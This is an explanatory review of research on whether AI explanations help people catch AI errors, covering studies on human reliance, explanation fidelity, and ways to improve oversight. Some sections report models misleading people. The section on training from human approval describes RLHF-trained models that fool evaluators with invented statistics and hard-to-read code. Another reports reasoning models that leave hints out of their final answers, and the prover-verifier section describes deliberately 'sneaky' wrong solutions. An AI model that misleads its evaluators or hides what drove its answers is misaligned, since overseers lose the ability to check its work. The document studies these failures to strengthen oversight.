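The persuasive explanation halves the share of both right and wrong answers she rejects, so she accepts more of the AI's errors. The revealing explanation helps her catch two more errors without rejecting any more right answers.

To tell the two apart, researchers have to show people right and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations, and score each kind of answer separately. The comparison group also has to see the AI's answers, or researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the answer alone.

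Some studies don't include both correct and incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so participants would have done best by always following it. The experiment with Greek teachers had the opposite problem, because every recommended grade was wrong.

The AI's accuracy compared with its users' also matters. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier results on explanations, and in every one the AI would have done better alone than with a person. In one of them, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the gap is that wide, almost anything that makes people defer to the AI will improve their accuracy.

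### Right and wrong answers scored separately

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 online workers to judge 50 people each. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether people had high or low incomes. Within each task, a third of the workers had no AI help, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short rule listing the facts that had been enough to produce it. The AI was right about 69% of the time on reoffending and 84% on income. After each case, all workers learned whether they had been right.

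On the income task, people did better with the AI's predictions than without them, but the explanations made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the explanations detectably improved accuracy. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the explanations didn't detectably change how often they followed either. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 hadn't seen explanations.

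With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. People also spent hardly any more time on each case when they were given explanations, so some may not have read them closely.

Bansal and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 in each group after screening. Each worker either classified 50 reviews of beers or books as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers who classified reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

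The comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation added. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of them.

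That flat average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The two effects can cancel out even if explanations greatly impair error detection, because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. For example, if an explanation raises acceptance of the 42 right verdicts by 2 percentage points and acceptance of the 8 wrong ones by 10 points, the average person gains 0.84 correct answers and loses 0.8.

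The highlighting may have misled people by leading them to stop reading early. If a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees the praise highlighted may never reach the complaint. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer the AI might give, including wrong ones.

Book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these errors obvious and so learned to rely on the AI less. But the AI made only eight errors in each set of reviews, so a few unusual reviews could account for the difference between the beer and book results.

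The researchers also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When its confidence was low, the screen also showed evidence for the other answer. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Even among the 25 reviews where the AI was least confident, it got 18 right, so doubting it more often wasn't enough unless people could also tell which seven it got wrong.

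### Clinicians and biased models

Online workers may lack the knowledge to use an explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

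Each clinician saw nine patients, according to The Hospitalist: two without any help, six with an AI's ratings, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80.

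Without help, the clinicians made the right judgment 73% of the time. The AI changed that figure by this many percentage points:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians had lost with the biased models, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had chosen explanations they considered obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was faulty.

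The heatmaps seem to have had little effect either way, which doesn't fit the idea that explanations always increase trust. If they had made clinicians trust every model more, the biased models should have done more harm with heatmaps than without. One reason for the small effect may be that nearly 67% of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who assumes a model is competent may take a highlighted bone as a sign that it found something there. Training might help, although the study didn't test it. The clinicians also answered an online survey rather than examining real patients.

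A study of specialists reading brain scans had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was about 7 correct readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant. Because the map always came last, the gain could also have come from more time with the case.

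### The average over a hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

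| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but relying on the better of the two alone would have worked better still, as with the Goldberg Rule. The results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people, so the 0.64 may be too high.

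People added the most on tasks where they were already better than the AI. In one study that used the same design for several tasks, people working alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are poorly placed to correct a model that is better at the task than they are.

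Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how to divide the work. That goes a little further than their evidence, because they compared overall performance and couldn't see whether explanations had led people to accept more right and wrong answers alike, as happened with the beer reviews. An average over many tasks could also hide a few in which explanations work well, and they acknowledge having too few studies to look for such combinations of task and explanation.

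### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task of that kind. They argue that people choose how much effort to spend on checking an AI, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. A simple version of their argument is that a person will check an answer when

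*q* × *v* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *v* is the value of correcting it and *c* is the cost of checking. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the original task leaves *c* where it was.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Participants who saw the route could therefore check the answer by following it and looking for a wall crossing, instead of having to solve the maze as the others did.

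On small and medium mazes, showing the route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where checking a route saved the most work, it reduced overreliance. It also improved overall accuracy, so people weren't just rejecting more correct and incorrect exits alike.

The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to check. When they wrote the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with the drawing, and about as many as with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

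People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, perfect checking is worth an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI were wrong only once in 100 mazes, checking would be worth 0.5 cents a maze even at the higher rate. As models improve, people have less reason to check any single answer, so explanations have to take even less effort to verify.

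Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a decision maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They also argue that in most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a cloudy patch on the X-ray. The doctor still has to decide whether the cloudiness is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, which is the hard part of the task. The highlighting shows where to look, but the AI could highlight the same patch whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. If the AI reports a broken wrist and marks the crack, the doctor may be able to confirm it at a glance. But if it reports no break, it has nothing to mark, and she has to search the whole image.

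Forecasts are harder still because the outcome hasn't happened yet, so no explanation can prove that a defendant will miss a court date or that a shop will sell 16 handbags. An explanation can at most expose a wrong input, such as a criminal record that belongs to somebody else, or show that the model left out a fact the person knows. This may be why the rules in the reoffending experiment did so little. They showed workers which facts had produced a prediction, but the workers already had those facts, which didn't reveal whether someone would reoffend.

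The maze result is strong evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the researchers built the mazes so that every error was visible in the explanation. Real explanations rarely make every error visible. An explanation with low fidelity may not show the faulty reasoning, and a model can reach a false conclusion from facts that are all true.

### What newer research adds

Research published in 2026 has not overturned the older results. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions they improve, and cites work from 2025 suggesting that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. It also distinguishes between kinds of users. A developer can use an explanation to repair a model, while a clinician needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant features.

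Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. They list explanations based on similar examples or influential features as having no effect. Methods that made people think harder before accepting an answer did better. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so the review provides little evidence about experts working with real systems.

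More hopefully, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that people reading radiology reports sometimes reached the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, even on tasks that people had got wrong without AI. The proposed reason is that the explanation made them reflect on their own judgment. An overseer needs this kind of effect, but an explanation could do little harm on tasks that people were already getting wrong.

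For experts, the clearest gains so far come from the AI's predictions, and explanations add only small and uncertain gains. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those eight didn't measure whether decisions improved. In one, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. The clinicians in Jabbour's study might have given similar ratings even while following a biased model.

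### How to score reliance

Researchers also disagree about what counts as relying on an AI too much. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of scoring the same decision. They give different results when the AI is wrong, depending on what the person thought before seeing its answer:

| First answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
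| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |

The traditional view concerns only whether the person's final answer was right. The appropriateness view covers only cases in which the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first, because only those cases show whether the person can choose between them. The dominance view concerns whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

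Suppose an AI gets 20 yes/no cases wrong. A doctor working alone would also get 12 of them wrong, but would get the other 8 right. After seeing the AI's answers, she changes 2 of her 8 right answers to wrong ones and keeps all her other answers. On the traditional view, she over-relied on the AI in 14 of the 20 cases, or 70%. On the appropriateness view, she correctly trusted herself in 6 of the 8 cases she first got right, or 75%.

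Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The AI misled her only twice, so making her more sceptical of it would fix at most two of the 14 wrong answers that reached patients. The traditional count matters more for judging oversight, because a patient suffers equally whether the doctor deferred to the AI or shared its mistake. The appropriateness score helps explain why the errors weren't caught.

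Fok and Weld also distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and nothing about a case looks unusual, accepting the AI's answer is a good strategy, even though it counts as over-reliance by outcome when the answer turns out to be wrong. Telling the doctor to be more careful won't help unless something gives her a reason to single out that case.

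The way researchers collect these scores can also change them. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, people answered before they saw the AI's advice, because the appropriateness view requires a first answer. Answering first also makes people do the task themselves. In the apartment experiments, the harm from showing the formula was no longer detectable when people priced every apartment before they saw the model. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis as soon as she opens the file doesn't form an independent answer first, so experiments that require one may underestimate how often she would accept a wrong diagnosis.

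## Written explanations from language models

A language model can answer a question and then write a paragraph defending its answer. Chatbot users often have no other explanation. An auditor can run a surrogate on many new cases and count how often it matches the model, but cannot test a written explanation this way. The model generates the defence the same way it generates the answer, and it can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

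The closest equivalent to measuring fidelity is testing whether people who read the rationale can predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports such a test with 28 people and GPT-4, by then an old model. Reading the explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

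### Whether the text describes the computation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer), plausibility (whether it seems coherent to readers), and utility (whether it helps readers do something). Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, which makes it easy for readers to assume the explanations are also faithful.

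Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale might be expected to mention the hint.

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, which can differ greatly from it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an extreme gap in three models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of cases, but never in its final answers. The other two mentioned it in their reasoning in about 98% of cases, but in only 3% and 5% of their answers. A user who read only the answer would almost never learn about the hint. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. Faithfulness is hard to judge in general, and two automatic methods in the same study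 disagreed, rating 70% and 83% of the reasoning as faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that mentioning the hint doesn't prove the hint influenced the reasoning. For example, if the hint is a professor's opinion that the answer is C, it might lead the model to recall facts that favour C. If the model then bases its answer on those facts, a rationale that lists them is incomplete but not false.

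How much it matters whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer depends on what the reader is checking. Someone who can follow each step of a mathematical proof can check whether it is valid without knowing how the model found it. But if a model relied on an applicant's race to refuse a loan and its explanation mentions only a low income, every sentence may be true and the reader will still miss the discrimination.

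### Visual puzzles and logic questions

An unfaithful rationale might still help people notice wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments in *The Persuasion Paradox*. The first two used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

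The second experiment divided 100 people into five groups. Each person solved ten puzzles, and the AI's answer was wrong on four of them. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a written explanation chose the correct panel 16% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer and the probability it gave to each option did so 38% of the time.

One group made 13 recoveries and the other made 30, out of 80 chances each, but each group had only 20 people and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .055). The groups also saw different puzzles, with answers from different models, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

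Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious about this result. An earlier version of their paper described accuracy and recovery as significantly higher with probabilities than with explanations. It also treated an automatic policy as a sixth group of participants. The policy accepted the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise used the person's answer. It scored 69.5%, well above the 60.5% scored by people who saw the probabilities, but it reused those people's answers. The latest version of the paper presents the policy only as a benchmark.

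The third experiment had a very different result. Another 80 people answered ten logic questions from the law school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six:

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
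| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group did better than the AI's 60% accuracy. People in it corrected nearly half of the AI's errors and overturned about a ninth of its right answers. Their *h*/*a* ratio was about 4.4, far above the 1.5 they needed to improve on an AI with that accuracy. For people who saw written explanations of the visual puzzles, the ratio was about 1.

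Cohen and colleagues think written explanations suit verbal problems better because readers don't have to translate words into shapes. How they worded the prompt may matter as much. They asked ChatGPT-5 for a short note on each of the four options, so people could compare the answers and not just read an argument for one of them. In the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used the same kind of question, arguments for the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

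Probabilities likely helped less here because ChatGPT-5 was usually very confident, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy improved so much that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with small groups. It's less clear whether the improvement in recovery was significant by itself, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

### Evidence that readers can open

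A rationale often summarises documents that the reader could consult directly. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and how certain the AI was. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw a written case for the verdict, another saw an account of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no real explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

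One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, and its explanation quoted a document in which the original speaker had said this only of badly placed windmills. A reader could open the document and confirm that the quotation was there and supported the verdict.

People said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. The 52% includes the group whose "explanation" only repeated the verdict; in the other two groups, the figure was about 60%. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside pages, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time, so putting the text on the same screen may make people much more likely to open it.

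The explanations didn't change how well people judged the AI:

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. The explanations do seem to have replaced some reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Opening fewer documents did no detectable harm here, perhaps because the explanations pointed to specific passages.

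The experiment is weaker evidence that the documents improved decisions, because Warren and colleagues had no comparison group without access to them. People also reported their own use of each source, and may have named the documents because that sounded more careful. Some trusted a document more simply because it contained statistics, although the researchers had hidden where the documents came from.

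Other work suggests that sources do help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. Adding sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Such contradictions are a useful warning, but a model that writes more coherently will produce fewer of them even if it makes as many mistakes.

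In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". This wording helps only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong.

### Answers that are nearly right

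A wrong answer is easiest to defend when it is close to the right one. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and reports must explain why the content is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied 450 people in Germany who used a mock social network. Each person read 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose which section of German law each illegal post broke.

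A third of participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested section with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several sections, with none marked as the AI's choice. The AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct section, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggestion. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 87%, a difference that could be due to chance. In those cases, people who saw both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

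The researchers had planted three kinds of error. Some suggestions were irrelevant to the post, some were related but too broad, and some were near misses, such as naming the law on inciting crimes when the post was hate speech. Near misses lowered accuracy the most and irrelevant suggestions the least. Much of the rationale for a near miss is true. In the hate speech example, the post does urge people to do something, and the reader has to notice the one legal element that doesn't fit. Showing both sides helped most with near misses.

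It's unclear how much of the benefit came from the arguments. The researchers wrote stronger arguments for the wrong section than for its rivals, and people still resisted choosing it. This may be mainly because the screen didn't recommend an answer. Testing a group that saw the list of sections with both sides argued and one section highlighted would help separate the two effects. People who saw both sides also didn't write better reasons in their own reports.

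### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare or score answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. If raters miss some errors, training can reward answers whose errors are hard to see.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each one. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers counted how often people approved wrong outputs before and after training:

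| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of arguments about such passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Before training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, they were consistent and supported by selective quotations or invented statistics. The second model learned to write tangled programs that evaluators found hard to read, so the evaluators relied on running a few simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but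 often failed the evaluator's first test.

People spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained ones', so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. For programming, the researchers used a stand-in for human approval, which they chose because students in a pilot had mostly judged programs with two or three simple tests.

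Both models had about seven billion parameters and are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The incentive remains wherever developers reward models for winning approval from people who can't fully check an answer.

### Training for text that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

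The researchers then tried to train for checkability, which they defined by two conditions. The model should produce correct solutions that a checker accepts (completeness), and no similar model should be able to produce a wrong solution that the checker accepts (soundness). They used a much smaller language model as the checker and repeated these steps:

1. Train the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
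2. Train the larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the checker. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the checker.
3. Add the new solutions to the checker's training examples and start again.

The sneaky role is meant to stop the checker from rewarding style. If a confident tone is enough for the checker to accept a solution, the sneaky solutions will use that tone, and the next round of training will train the checker to ignore it.

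Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more correctly. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and more accurate, but less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

People seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky solutions as training went on, because the flaws became subtler. This result matters most for oversight, but it comes from a pilot study with design problems. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one set of fairly easy problems.

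Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they could avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this. The first model stays fixed, so it loses no accuracy, and the second learns to translate the first model's solutions into a form that a checker can verify. The method has not yet been tested with people. Those tests will need to include wrong solutions, because the second model could hide an error by smoothing over a faulty step to make the solution easier to read.

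### What a simplified rationale leaves out

Most users already read a simplified version. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Each group had about 25 people:

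| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people a model's full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that full reasoning persuades people without informing them. Most of the benefit disappeared when people saw a summary instead. The groups were too small to settle the matter, but only showing arguments for and against clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

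A summary can hide an error that the full text would reveal. In an invented example, a model has to calculate a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram for a patient who weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, but it multiplies 154 by 5 without converting the weight. In the full text, a nurse can see "154 × 5 = 770" and notice the wrong unit. The summary reads "The standard dose for this patient's weight is 770 milligrams", which is as clear as the correct version with 350 would be. To check the dose, she needs the weight, its unit and the multiplication, which summaries tend to omit.

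Rearranging the reasoning can also make it harder to check, even if nothing is left out. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats and planted a single error in some of them. People preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often reported errors in correct solutions, and they often said they trusted the solutions highly but were not very willing to check them.

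Readers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to what a summary should keep. A summary written for checking would keep the inputs, the intermediate results and the exact passages the answer depends on, and it would give the best case for the second-best answer. The nurse would then see the weight of 154 pounds next to the dose per kilogram. Showing the full chain of reasoning would be worse, because a long chain takes time to read and its length alone can raise readers' confidence.

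## Procedures that help people override better

Besides giving reviewers better explanations, an organisation can change when they see the model's answer, which cases they review, what they learn afterwards, or who does the reviewing. Any of these changes should help reviewers either correct more of the model's errors (a higher *h*) or overturn fewer of its right answers (a lower *a*).

### Judging before seeing the answer

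People who have already seen a model's answer tend to look for reasons to agree with it. If they have to give their own answer before seeing the model's, they work from the evidence, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. This requirement is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to interrupt quick, habitual decisions.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained its benefits. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Some workers saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after one of the three forcing steps, which were giving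 their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

| Workers who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected but hardly changed their overall score, which implies that people also made more mistakes when the AI was right. On meals the AI got right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing step. Their *h*/*a* ratio therefore rose from about 0.3 to 0.8, still below the 3 they needed to improve on the AI.

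The results combine all three steps, which didn't differ significantly, so they provide little evidence about judging first in particular. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chose a design based on user ratings would probably pick one that let more errors through.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a harder test in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy to 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half of the physicians classified each recording before they saw the AI's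 answer and could then revise their classification. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. Across the whole experiment, physicians who did so were about as accurate as those who saw the answer first. The two groups' combined accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI's recommendations for the last ten were all wrong, so accuracy there equals the share that physicians rejected. Those who saw the AI's answer first rejected 65%, and those who judged first rejected 52%.

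The physicians who judged first didn't become significantly less accurate on their own as the AI got worse, but they gave up so many correct answers that their final accuracy was lower than their unaided accuracy. Their confidence in their first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests they took the growing disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes. Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. In the last set, anyone who had recognised the problem could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.

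The trial has limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, and nobody could examine a patient or see other test results. All participants went through the same rapid decline in the same order. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. Confusion about this mismatch may partly explain the lower accuracy in that set.

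The AI's errors were probably easier to confirm in the meal experiment. Someone who had noticed rice on the plate could see that the AI had missed it, while a doctor unsure about a faint murmur could only replay the recording. Making a judgment before seeing the model's gives people an independent answer, but they still need a reason to prefer their own.

### Feedback on overrides

A record of past overrides could supply that reason. A doctor who learned that most of her overrides had been wrong might make fewer of them, which would lower *a*. If she also learned which kinds of cases she had been right about, she could keep overriding the model in those and preserve *h*.

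*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes the most relevant test, in which 272 participants saw information about an AI's performance, rather than their own, in one of five forms. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, didn't improve their decisions. They decided better when they saw how it had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, though they didn't report understanding the system any better.

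Suppose an AI reads 90% of chest X-rays correctly but only 60% of those from patients who have had lung surgery. For a doctor's overrides to improve accuracy, their *h*/*a* ratio must be above 9 across all patients, but only above 1.5 among the surgical patients. If she relied on the overall figure, she would defer to the AI whether or not a patient had had surgery.

Feedback on a person's own overrides is harder to provide. Even if each of a doctor's overrides had only a 50% chance of being right, she would get at least 24 out of 40 right about 13% of the time, so that record is weak evidence that she improves on the model. Nobody ever learns whether some overrides were right, such as a decision to detain a defendant whom a risk scale would release. A score that covers only overrides also leaves out the model errors that the reviewer accepted.

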